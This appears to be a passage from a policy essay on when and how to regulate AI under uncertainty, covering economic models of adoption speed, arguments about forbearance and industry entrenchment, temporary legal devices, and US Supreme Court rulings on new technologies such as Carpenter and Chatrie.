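In a numerical example, the planner initially puts the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, partly because its potential for damage also grows faster. Most of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

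These long delays come largely from slow learning. Under the model's updating formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and 40 years lower it to about 3 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that this learning happens at the same rate however many sectors have switched, so in their model a society that uses almost no AI discovers its dangers as quickly as one that uses it everywhere.

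*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changed that assumption. In its two-period model, harm can come to light early only if people use the technology, and wider use makes an early warning more likely. Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 10 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 30, and that both periods count equally. A planner who cannot learn should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below one third. A planner who can learn from use and undo adoption should adopt it fully and at once for any chance up to one half, because if the first period reveals harm, the planner can stop before the second.

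If adoption is irreversible and the numbers stay the same, immediate full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below 20 percent. At 25 percent, the planner should limit first-period adoption to three quarters of the maximum. (These figures use the payoffs in the 2024 draft's proofs, which two of the draft's formulas do not match.) Even a fairly pessimistic planner may want some early adoption, because a small amount, though irreversible, can reveal enough to be worth the risk.

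These two models reach different conclusions about AI mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from. Each is probably right about some harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an agent tries to break out of a simulated network, so a regulator could delay its release and still learn about that danger. They would find it much harder to learn there what ten years of chatbot use does to schoolchildren. That harm may also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that anyone could get language models out of secondary schools after learning that they damaged education. For a harm like this, a regulator might allow a trial in a few schools. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. A planner who wanted to spread adoption over decades would have had to act almost at once.

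In both models the planner sees the same evidence as everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo dropped that assumption in their 2024 paper. In their model, a firm learns privately about its technology as it develops it, and the regulator does not know what, how quickly, or even whether the firm will learn. Development is irreversible, and the firm always wants at least as much of it as the regulator does. They looked for the policy with the best guaranteed payoff, whatever the firm learns. Unlike minimax regret, this criterion judges a policy by its worst outcome and ignores how much better the regulator might have done.

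The best policy is simple. The firm pays a fixed fee to take part, then develops the technology without further tax until it reaches a hard limit. Below the limit, the firm can respond to bad news, and any news bad enough to make a firm this keen stop would have persuaded the regulator too. The limit protects the public from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which the firm is just hopeful enough to continue when the regulator would stop given the same information. If the regulator only taxes each further step of development, months without an accident can keep the firm going, and there is no bound on how badly the public may do. When the regulator can learn too, it should move the limit as its beliefs change.

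In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn both by using the technology and as time passes. The best policy is then a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Among the policies that give the best guarantee, whatever the firm learns or wants, this cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters because a regulator that is expected to give in later has little influence now.

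These models support a broad rule that officials keep revising, at least for a technology that nobody can take back. That conclusion depends heavily on the worst-case criterion, however, and a regulator with good reason to trust what firms were learning could do better with a looser policy. The models also represent all of development with a single number. A real regulator would have to cap something it could measure, such as computing power or the number of users, and neither is a precise indicator of what a system can do.

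None of these models includes a regulator that decides one case at a time. Such a regulator leaves the pace of adoption to firms, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model firms adopt too fast whenever they bear only part of the damage. They may also start in the wrong sectors. For instance, a social media company may profit from AI-written disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A uniform tax on AI can slow every sector without changing the order in which they adopt it. The regulator can change that order by keeping AI out of only the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

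Case-by-case penalties could also slow firms down, if firms expected to pay for the harm they caused. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that tools applied after the fact, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This is probably the best support in formal economics for narrow decisions. It applies best to harms like the break-in, which a developer can afford to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent a disaster whose damages would be many times what the firm could pay.

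### The case for forbearance

Many scholars of law and economics think premature rules are the bigger danger. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission to the White House science office, recommends "strategic forbearance". Agencies would enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety against AI firms, collect evidence, and write rules for AI only once they knew what the problems were. The Center argues that rules written earlier are likely to forbid useful products and miss harmful ones.

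This reflects a belief that r is high. Hurwitz and Manne, in *Regulating into Uncertainty*, observe that markets constantly inform firms of their mistakes through prices, profits and losses, and that regulation has no comparable process. In a passage the Center quotes, they write that customers would have ignored Amazon Prime if it had been a bad idea, but a bad rule keeps the force of law. The Center's account of self-driving cars shows how old rules can stay in force when officials struggle even to make exceptions to them. American safety standards assume a human driver and require, for example, a foot-operated brake. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to invite public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without receiving a decision.

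The Center's main success story is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration license launches and investigate accidents, but barred it for years from issuing safety rules for the vehicles' design unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. The industry then developed reusable rockets, and the agency gained flight data for later standards. Waiting produced useful information in this case, but the conditions were favourable, since the people most at risk had accepted the risk and the agency could still protect everyone on the ground. An AI agent can harm parties that never accepted the risk, such as a company whose network it breaks into.

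Other evidence for waiting to regulate is weaker. The Center cites an estimate that conflicting state privacy laws could cost American firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, and presents this as the cost of premature regulation. But the estimate is about conflicts between laws, and a single national rule adopted early would avoid most of that cost. Gans mentions a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. This shows that legal uncertainty can discourage invention. But product liability is general law applied case by case, which is roughly what the Center wants to rely on.

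Hurwitz and Manne leave room for agencies to act, and they want rules that produce information and change in response to it. They borrow an example from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which traffic lights reset their timing each morning to fit the previous day's traffic. The lights cause some needless queues at first, but their timing improves. Like the adjustable caps in Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, the lights apply to everyone from the first day.

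The Center also wants future AI rules to expire unless officials renew them. In the two-period example, an expiry date removes r, because an unneeded rule lapses. It also exposes a needed rule to q if the industry can block a renewal as easily as a new rule. With C at 10, H at 30 and a 30 percent chance of danger, an expiring rule beats a permanent one only if r is more than about 1.3 times q. An expiring rule beats waiting whenever the chance of danger exceeds 25 percent, however large q is, because waiting leaves the second period equally exposed to industry opposition.

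The Center also asks Congress to override state laws on how firms design, develop and train AI models. This fits badly with its own argument, because it would be a broad, early decision that closes off options. If the danger turned out to be real, states could no longer respond with laws of that kind, and the public would depend on Congress or a federal agency to act in time. A regulator that relies on option value has to protect its ability to act later, which takes staff, legal powers and access to information. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal on transformative AI, argues for building that capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

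Deciding in advance when the waiting will end also helps. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that officials can observe, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would prompt officials to reassess their plans, but a legislature could go further and require action when a trigger is met. For example, after the first break-in by an AI agent, it could require the regulator to propose a general rule once ten more companies had reported such a break-in.

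## How delay can favour the regulated industry

The two-period example took as given the chance, q, that an industry blocks a later rule. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, tried to explain why q might be high. He argued that American agencies put off regulating a new technology because they cannot yet produce the evidence the law requires, and that the industry meanwhile grows strong enough to defeat the rule they eventually propose.

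### How an industry becomes entrenched

Before an American agency makes an important rule, it must publish a proposal and answer every comment that raises a serious point. Firms that oppose the rule can flood the agency with comments. The agency must also estimate the rule's costs and benefits, usually for review by a White House office, and if someone sues, it must show a court that it acted reasonably. These steps require evidence, which is scarce when a technology is new. Suppose that after one break-in the AI regulator proposed to bar agents from other companies' systems. Developers would ask how often agents misuse such access and what customers would lose without it. If the regulator could answer neither question, it might well withdraw the proposal and wait.

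Wansley uses "entrenchment" to describe the growth of interests and habits around a technology until restricting it is politically very hard. A young industry often consists of small firms with no lobbyists or trade association. As it grows, it acquires both, and it employs more people who have a stake in its survival. The public also gets used to the technology. In 1990, only about 5 million Americans subscribed to a mobile phone service. If phones caused cancer (there is no evidence that they do), Congress could probably have restricted them then. Today the public would resist restrictions even if no phone company lobbied against them.

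His fullest example of a powerful industry is fracking, in which companies pump liquid into rock to release oil and gas. They had done this since 1949, but it became widespread only in the 2000s, and nobody knew whether it contaminated groundwater. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a draft report on Pavillion, Wyoming, which found that fracking chemicals had probably reached the local aquifer. After intense criticism, the agency handed the investigation to the state, and the company whose wells were suspected paid for part of it. The final report, in 2015, found it unlikely that fracking fluids had risen as far as the water wells. By then an industry-funded study had attributed 2.1 million American jobs to unconventional oil and gas.

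The sequence fits the theory, but the draft report may have been wrong. Natural gas also emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same energy, so an early ban might have done more harm than good. Wansley concedes that he can only offer examples and cannot prove his claims in general. He chose those examples himself, and a proper test would also include industries that grew large and still lost.

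A regulator can often bring an enforcement case before it could defend a rule, because a case needs no public comment period and no cost-benefit analysis. But an order against one developer leaves the others free to grow, hire lobbyists and connect their agents to customers' computers. Unless the penalty is large enough to frighten investors away from the whole industry, the industry will become entrenched about as quickly as if the regulator had done nothing.

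### The Collingridge dilemma

Wansley's argument is a political version of a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). Langdon Winner similarly wrote that year that first choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, a point that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies to early congressional hearings on AI.

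Expense and political resistance are different obstacles. If a hospital has rebuilt its records around an AI system, removing the system will cost money, and a regulator should count that cost even if nobody lobbies. Some of the cost comes from having used a system that has already benefited patients. If an industry's influence defeats a rule that is still worth its cost, the public simply loses, and only this case is clearly a failure of government.

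Habit is harder to judge, because people who refuse to give up a product after five years may have learned something about its value that the regulator did not know. Wansley admits that it is awkward for officials to act now to prevent a future majority from coming to like a technology. He would still allow this where later judgement is likely to be distorted, for instance because people discount evidence that their past choices were mistaken.

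He also worries that opinions harden once a technology becomes associated with one cultural group, and cites an experiment on nanotechnology by Dan Kahan and colleagues. People who knew almost nothing about nanotechnology did not divide along cultural lines. Among those who had read two paragraphs on its risks and benefits, 86 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values thought the benefits were greater, against 23 percent of people with egalitarian or communitarian values. Wansley takes this as a reason to keep a new product off the market for a while. But the participants divided after only reading about nanotechnology, so a public argument over a ban could divide people before they had used the product.

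*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep regulation flexible, or forecast a technology's effects before it spreads. Collingridge favoured arrangements that adapt to new evidence. But flexibility only helps if officials can still tighten a rule later, and Wansley argues that they may have lost the power to do so by then.

For some kinds of AI, the time for easy change may already have passed. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that people already use AI so widely that strict regulation would mostly shut down good uses, such as scientific research, and leave many malicious ones. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that there is still a short time to make AI agents serve their users' interests by law, before their infrastructure becomes hard to change. Both could be right,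 since each new kind of product starts without settled habits around it. But political power carries over from one product to the next, since a firm that already employs lobbyists to defend its chatbots can use them to defend its agents.

### Warnings in place of rules

In *Agency Threats*, the law professor Tim Wu (2011) defended threats as a way for agencies to act before they have enough evidence for a rule. Officials use warning letters, speeches and private meetings to tell firms what they expect and hint at what may follow. Wu shared the fear that an industry's norms and business models will become fixed without the public having a say, but he also thought that a rule based on poor facts is likely to last a long time. An agency can make a threat quickly, and he believed it could usually retract an unnecessary one. He recommended threats for industries in rapid change and found them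 much harder to justify in settled ones.

One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC. Powell told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month the company agreed to stop and pay $15,000.

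Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objected that Wu had offered a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or, in an emergency, make a rule quickly. Brito also pointed out that a threat that changes firms' behaviour can harm them just as a rule can, and that officials who know too little to write a good rule can't make a good threat either.

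Brito mainly objects that agencies can make threats without being held accountable for them. A firm can challenge a rule in court, but a court may refuse to hear a challenge to a warning letter because the agency has not yet decided anything. He cites the warning letters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has sometimes advised government buyers to avoid a company until it complied, while arguing in court that the company was suing too early.

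Brito studies the firm that sold Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets, as a desk toy. Children swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines. The firm changed its labels and cooperated in a recall, but, in Brito's account, threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission still drove it out of business. The case is good evidence that a threat can have as much effect as a ban, but weaker evidence that the agency was wrong, since the magnets did injure children.

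Nathan Cortez argued in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that agencies' threats can become weak defaults that officials don't revisit until a tragedy forces them to. He blamed this for the FDA's failure to keep up with medical software. He thought agencies should use threats only briefly, before taking binding action, and praised the FCC for turning its internet principles into rules.

The FCC's record is less encouraging, because the agency relied on threats and so put off finding out whether it had the power to carry them out. As Brito recounts, it used its unenforceable principles in 2008 to rule against Comcast, a much larger company than Madison River. Comcast sued, and in 2010 a federal court held that the FCC had no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service. The agency adopted binding rules later that year, six years after Powell's speech, and Verizon challenged those too.

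Brito and Cortez may both be right, but about different firms. Madison River and the magnet seller gave in, while Comcast fought and won. A few cases cannot show that small firms generally give in and large ones resist, but if they do, informal warnings about AI agents would restrain start-ups more than the large developers whose systems are most capable.

Agencies have a strong incentive to use threats anyway. Dickinson argues that American rulemaking has ossified, becoming so slow and burdensome that agencies avoid it and turn to guidance and informal enforcement. Huddleston (2023) notes that critics call the result "regulatory dark matter", while others value the freedom it gives agencies to be enterprising.

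### When early rules do the locking in

Early choices, whether to regulate or not, can make later ones difficult or impossible, an effect scholars call path dependence. Dickinson warns that premature rules can fix an early design in place and protect the firms that already use it. Large firms may present their own methods to regulators as "best practices", knowing that competitors with other designs will struggle to comply. They may also ask for rules against a particular competitor. In a 2025 letter that Dickinson cites, OpenAI urged the American government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *Regulating Yesterday's Market*, in The Daily Economy, quotes Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that broad early rules limit the direction of innovation across a whole industry.

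Rules can also outlive the conditions they were written for. Congress passed the main American law against hacking in the 1980s, when few people used computers. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reading of that law, noting that it would have made criminals of millions of people who broke computer-use policies. Federal courts had disagreed about that reading for years. General wording only partly solves this problem. Dickinson adds that Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 without reference to particular technologies, but home video recorders and streaming still produced disputes that nobody had foreseen.

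As in the two-period example, the danger of lock-in does not by itself favour either acting or waiting. But if Wansley is right about political power, some rules are more likely to persist than others. An industry that can block a new rule can probably also weaken or repeal an old one that hurts all its members. So early rules are most likely to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone if a powerful firm likes them, as it might like a requirement to hold a licence that its smaller competitors cannot afford. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) suggests that regulators should by default stay neutral between established firms and innovators. For an AI regulator, that would mean preferring a rule that sets a result, such as a limit on unauthorised access, to one that requires a particular company's method of preventing it.

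Delay can also lead to a rule that is too strict. In what Wansley calls reverse entrenchment, one vivid accident turns the public against a technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, and lawmakers restrict it permanently. The least careful firm can cause this even if most firms are careful. Wansley thought self-driving cars were at risk of reverse entrenchment and suggested early limits on testing, partly to protect the industry.

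### Keeping a decision temporary

Several legal devices let officials act early without settling the question permanently. They differ most in what happens if officials then do nothing, which matters because Wansley and Cortez both expect inaction.

| Device | Result if officials take no further action | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium tied to an experiment | The ban ends soon after the experiment | Firms selling the technology |
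| Interim final rule | The rule stays, unless it has an end date | Supporters of the rule |
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses | Firms the rule restricts |
| Review date | The rule stays | Supporters of the rule |
| Trigger | Nothing changes, unless the law sets a default | Usually the industry |

Wansley would let an agency impose a moratorium, or temporary ban, on a technology while the agency runs randomised experiments on it. The agency would need to show only that a serious risk is plausible, meaning consistent with existing science. The fear that fluoride in drinking water is dangerous would fail this test. Courts would review the ban's start, end and scope, but not the design of the experiment. After the experiments, the agency would have to lift the ban or start an ordinary rulemaking, though it could keep the ban in place while it wrote the rule. Investors would then bet more on whether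 the technology was safe and less on whether its makers could avoid regulation.

The full scheme needs a new statute, a precisely defined technology and a harm that shows up quickly. Wansley thinks "e-cigarettes" is precise enough and "biotechnology" is not. By that standard, "AI" is surely too vague, but "agents that can log in to other companies' systems" might be precise enough. A regulator could let 400 companies use such agents for a year, give half of them an extra safeguard chosen at random, and compare the number of break-ins. But if one company in a thousand suffers a break-in each year, there will probably be none during the trial. Developers may also have replaced the agents by the time the trial ends.

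Wansley accepts that experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, and too slow for harms that take decades to appear. His proposal therefore does not cover some of the dangers that most worry people about advanced AI. Established firms might also use a moratorium to keep out new competitors. He replies that such firms often prefer to buy their way into a growing market, as tobacco companies did with e-cigarettes. This reply is only partly reassuring, because tobacco companies could have sought a ban instead.

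An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency invites comments afterwards. American law allows this when an agency has "good cause" to skip the usual procedure. Agencies issued 15 percent of major rules this way between 2003 and 2010. Courts have read the exception narrowly, and the agency needs an emergency that a court will recognise. Courts have accepted a series of helicopter accidents and a hunting season that threatened a species with extinction. A federal appeals court has held that a rule's limited nature is not enough to justify skipping prior comment, and Wansley doubts that an agency could cite fear of future lobbying as good cause. An AI regulator would have a much better case after several break-ins than after one. Even a successful interim rule can last too long, because nothing in the procedure Wansley describes forces the agency to replace it.

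The International Center for Law & Economics wants AI rules to have sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless it is renewed. A sunset clause works if the agency collects evidence while the rule is in force and has the staff to make the case for renewal. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wants renewals to pass the same scrutiny as new rules. This would bring back all the hurdles that Wansley describes, at a time when the industry is stronger.

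Sunsets can also fail when there are too many regulations to review in time. In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under which its regulations would expire if it did not assess them on time. More than 18,000 regulations could have expired, according to one of the essays introduced in The Regulatory Review's *The Biden Administration Should Not Sunset the Sunset Rule*. The next administration set out to repeal the rule.

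Adler and Walker (2023) would put expiry dates on the statutes that give agencies their powers. Agencies often use old statutes for purposes that Congress never considered, and an expiry date would give Congress a reason to revisit them. This is risky for AI, because if Congress could not agree on a renewal, the regulator would lose the power to make even narrow decisions.

Review dates are gentler than expiry dates because a rule survives a missed review, but this also lets officials ignore them. American law requires agencies to plan a review of their significant regulations every ten years, to see how they affect small businesses and other small organisations. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Sundown for the SUNSET Rule?* explains that the health department adopted its sunset rule because it found that it was not reviewing all of these regulations. Someone outside the agency must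 be able to force the review, and for AI the review would have to come much sooner than ten years.

A trigger, such as the tenth reported break-in, must be an event that outsiders can verify. Firms must also have a duty to report such events, and the trigger must have a consequence that officials cannot easily avoid. Without the duty to report, firms can avoid setting off the trigger by keeping quiet. A badly chosen trigger may also miss the real danger, for example if agents stop breaking into networks and start tricking employees into giving them passwords.

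Legislatures usually respond to the risk of delay by setting the agency a deadline. As *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* observes, Congress can control when an agency decides, even though it cannot fully control in advance what the agency will decide. But agencies can miss deadlines, and an industry that benefits from delay will be glad if they do. A legislature can change that incentive with a strict default rule that takes effect if the agency is late. For example, if AI agents would lose all access to other companies' systems the day after the deadline, their developers would have good reason to help the regulator finish on time.

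## How the US Supreme Court has ruled on new technologies

After the U.S. Supreme Court rules narrowly on a new technology, it returns to the questions it left open only if someone brings a suitable case and at least four Justices vote to hear it. Nobody can set the Court a deadline for doing so. Its record therefore offers some evidence of what happens after a narrow ruling when officials are not required to revisit the open questions.

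The evidence has limits. There are only a few such cases, and the Court picked them from the thousands of requests it receives each year. They concern what the Constitution allows governments to do to people, and none required the Court to decide how safe a product should be. The Justices also had more reason for caution than an AI regulator has, because Congress cannot easily undo constitutional rulings.

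### "Embarrass the future"

The Court's favourite warning about new technology comes from a tax dispute. Minnesota taxed the whole fleet of Northwest Airlines, which had its headquarters there, although the planes spent much of their time in other states. In 1944 the Court upheld the tax by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that judges who apply old rules to the "totally new problems" of aeroplanes and radio should take care not to "embarrass the future". The Court did not decide whether other states could tax part of such a fleet, and ten years later it let Nebraska tax a share of another airline's planes.

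In City of Ontario v. Quon (2010), a California police department had read text messages that Sergeant Jeff Quon sent on a pager it issued, to find out whether its monthly character limit was too low. Many of the messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit. Quon argued that the search violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Court held that the search was reasonable even if Quon had a right to expect privacy in the messages, and it did not decide whether he had that right. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that judges risk error if they say too much about a technology before its role in society is clear. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but called changing times a "feeble excuse" for not deciding.

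A month later, a federal appeals court reconsidered a case about emails that Georgia officials had obtained from an internet provider. It had earlier held that the sender had no right to privacy in them. Citing the narrow ruling in Quon, the court withdrew that holding and also ruled narrowly, deciding that the sender could not sue over the emails because the law was too unclear.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court repeated Frankfurter's advice while upholding a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. In all three cases, the cautious ruling let the government do what it wanted. When a court declines to decide whether someone has a right, whoever is already acting can usually continue. In AI regulation, that is normally the developer, so leaving questions open is more likely to favour the industry.

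### What lower courts did with Carpenter

The government lost Carpenter v. United States (2018), the case with the best evidence about its aftermath. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. Under the "third-party doctrine", which dates from the 1970s, people generally lost Fourth Amendment protection for information they had given to a business such as a bank. The Court refused to extend that doctrine to Carpenter's records and held that obtaining seven days of them was a search, which normally requires a warrant.

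The Court quoted Frankfurter again and called its decision narrow. WilmerHale's *Digital Data Privacy One Year After Carpenter* (2019) lists three questions the Justices left open: whether police could freely obtain records for a shorter period, follow a phone in real time, or demand a "tower dump", a list of every phone that connected to a particular mast at a given time.

*The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson, 2021) examined all 857 federal and state judgments that applied Carpenter up to March 2021. In 217 of them, judges decided whether there had been a search. The Supreme Court had set no clear test in Carpenter, but it had mentioned several features of phone records that mattered. Lower courts relied mostly on three of these: how revealing the data were, how much the police had collected, and whether the person had disclosed them voluntarily. For example,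 one appeals court ruled that using a hidden camera to record four short clips near a suspect's door over six hours was not a search, partly because the camera had captured far less than the phone records in Carpenter did.

Tokson concluded that Carpenter was "workable". Judges rarely criticised it openly. In 29 of the 217 rulings, they applied a strong version of the old doctrine that was arguably in tension with Carpenter, and the proportion fell as they became used to the new law. This is roughly what defenders of narrow rulings hope for.

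But the courts agreed less than "workable" suggests. In 88 of the 217 rulings, judges discussed none of the features Carpenter mentioned. Federal courts found a search in 21.9 percent of their rulings and state courts in 60.6 percent, according to Perkins Coie's *Aftermath of Carpenter*, a law firm's summary of the study. Tokson (2022), in *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States*, found no link between outcomes and the party of the president who appointed the judge, and suggested that state judges were more open to the new law because they had less experience with the old. Differences between the cases that state and federal courts heard may also explain some of the gap. Brownstein (2023) complained that Carpenter gave lower courts no significant guidance, and even *The Aftermath of Carpenter*, the full version of Tokson's study, calls the opinion "notoriously vague". Nobody has made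 a similar count of rulings that applied a wide decision, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from Carpenter's narrowness.

Many defendants gained nothing from Carpenter. Under the "good faith exception", prosecutors can use evidence from an unconstitutional search if the police reasonably relied on existing law or on a warrant. Tokson and Gentithes (2025) call it the most substantial obstacle for defendants seeking a remedy in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*. Of the 399 judgments that substantively applied Carpenter to a search, 144 used the exception and did not decide whether there had been a search. In most of these, police had obtained phone records without a warrant, as in Carpenter. A wide ruling in 2018 would not have helped those defendants either, though an earlier one might have.

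Carpenter's narrowness made the problem worse for the questions it left open. On 30 June 2026, eight years after Carpenter, a federal court in New York ruled on a tower dump and observed that lower courts had been slow to take up the issue. When postal inspectors asked for their warrant, only one decision in that court's region had dealt with tower dumps, and it was unpublished. The court held that the inspectors had acted in good faith, partly because they had so little law to guide them. Leaving lower courts to experiment works only if they answer the open questions, and the good-faith exception lets them avoid doing so. As Tokson points out, the exception also rewards police for using aggressive new surveillance tools before a court can forbid them.

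### Chatrie and the questions left open

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The ruling in Carpenter covered seven days of records, so judges had to decide whether obtaining two hours of them was also a search.

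The lower courts disagreed about the geofence warrant in Chatrie's case. The trial judge found that it violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good faith exception. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that there had been no search at all. The full court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. It upheld the result in one sentence, followed by nine separate opinions running to 126 pages, according to NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, which took Chatrie's side. Bloomberg Law's *Police Use of Geofence Warrants Splits Courts Over 4th Amendment* described a conflict between the Fourth Circuit panel and the Fifth Circuit.

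In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining even two hours of phone location data is a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected any period of unrestricted access, because judges would then have to decide whether it lasted two hours or six days, and how often the police could start again. It also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Google's service. The decision was much broader than *Carpenter* and settled one of the main questions *Carpenter* had left open.

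The lower courts' experiments seem to have contributed little to that answer. In Tokson's count, judges mentioned the amount of data more often than any other feature, in 116 rulings. Voluntary disclosure came up in 61 and counted against the defendant in more than four fifths of them. The Supreme Court counted neither point in the government's favour, and the majority readily acknowledged relying mainly on Carpenter. The Court did have better information about the technology. Carpenter's phone company had logged his position about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Google's service typically recorded a phone's position 720 times a day and could place it within 20 metres.

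While the courts were deciding, Google settled much of the matter itself. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google worked out the three-step procedure with law enforcement officials. In Chatrie's case the police at first wanted the fuller data on all 19 users and, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted, narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In July 2025 the company moved the data onto users' phones and said it could no longer answer such warrants. The Supreme Court ruled on the practice 11 months later. Google's choice happened to protect privacy, but another company might have chosen differently, and no public official had decided the question.

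Even then, the Court did not decide whether the three-step warrant was valid or whether the good faith exception applied. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will gain nothing from his victory and says nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant. The ruling still matters for other companies that keep customers' location data, such as Starbucks. Tower dumps are also still disputed. FindLaw reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi upheld a refusal to issue warrants for them.

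In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito quoted the phrase "embarrass the future" against the majority. He objected that the Court was making sweeping statements about an obsolete procedure, and that the limits it had promised in Carpenter had weakened within eight years. He has a point about the limits. Carpenter's result was narrow, but the Court reasoned that phone records are revealing and that people can hardly avoid creating them, and this reasoning applied to two hours of data almost as well as to seven days.

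### Narrow results with broad remarks

Moody v. NetChoice (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or arrange posts. An industry group asked the courts to strike the laws down entirely. The Supreme Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered little beyond Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page, though the laws covered more. But Justice Kagan wrote in the Court's opinion that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the choices platforms make in arranging feeds like these.

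*Minimalism Mingling with Maximalism* (Calvert, 2024) describes Justice Alito's objection that the Court's guidance in *Moody* was unnecessary and nonbinding. Alito warned that premature answers about new technology can quickly become embarrassing. But less than seven months later, the Court cited *Moody* in the TikTok case for the principle that selecting and presenting content is a form of speech.

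Remarks like these can also help people the justice did not have in mind. In 2017 the Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. In the Court's opinion, Kennedy warned that whatever judges said about the internet might soon be obsolete, then called social media "the modern public square". Alito complained about such loose language. As Calvert recounts, Florida quoted the phrase in 2024 to defend its restrictions on platforms, and Alito himself quoted it with approval. A regulator that adds general comments to an order against one firm may find it just as hard to control how others use them, although firms would probably prefer some guidance to none.

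### TikTok and the power left with the president

The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case in about a month. TikTok and a group of its users asked the Court to block the ban on 16 December 2024, and the Court heard the case on 10 January and ruled on 17 January, two days before the ban was due to start. They argued that the law imposing the ban violated their First Amendment rights. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about who owns a platform. It then upheld the law because of the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million American users from China. It stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

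The TikTok ruling was narrow in what it settled for other cases, but it immediately let the government shut down one of the country's largest platforms. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, and the Court replied that lawmakers may act on reasonable predictions before they have all the evidence. A cautious court can therefore leave room for a legislature to act early, which is useful to anyone who wants laws on AI before a disaster.

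The TikTok ruling also left the president with considerable power. The law lets the president decide whether a sale has ended foreign control, and extend the ban to other apps controlled by foreign adversaries if those apps pose a significant threat to national security. It allowed a single delay of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was making progress. President Trump instead told officials not to enforce the ban and repeatedly extended that order. In *The US Supreme Court's TikTok Ruling is a Scandal*, Douek (2025) argued that the ruling's main effect was to give the government "enormous power" over a speech platform, which the president could force offline at any time.

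Congress granted that power, and a broad opinion upholding the law would also have left it in place. The narrow opinion's particular fault is that it gave little indication of what would count as an abuse. Sharp (2026), in *Judicial Underreach*, likewise criticises the Court for missing a chance to explain how judges should weigh national security against online speech. The Court also cannot be sure that its ruling will stay narrow. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, in remarks posted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, observed that calling a decision narrow has never stopped lawyers from using it in later cases.

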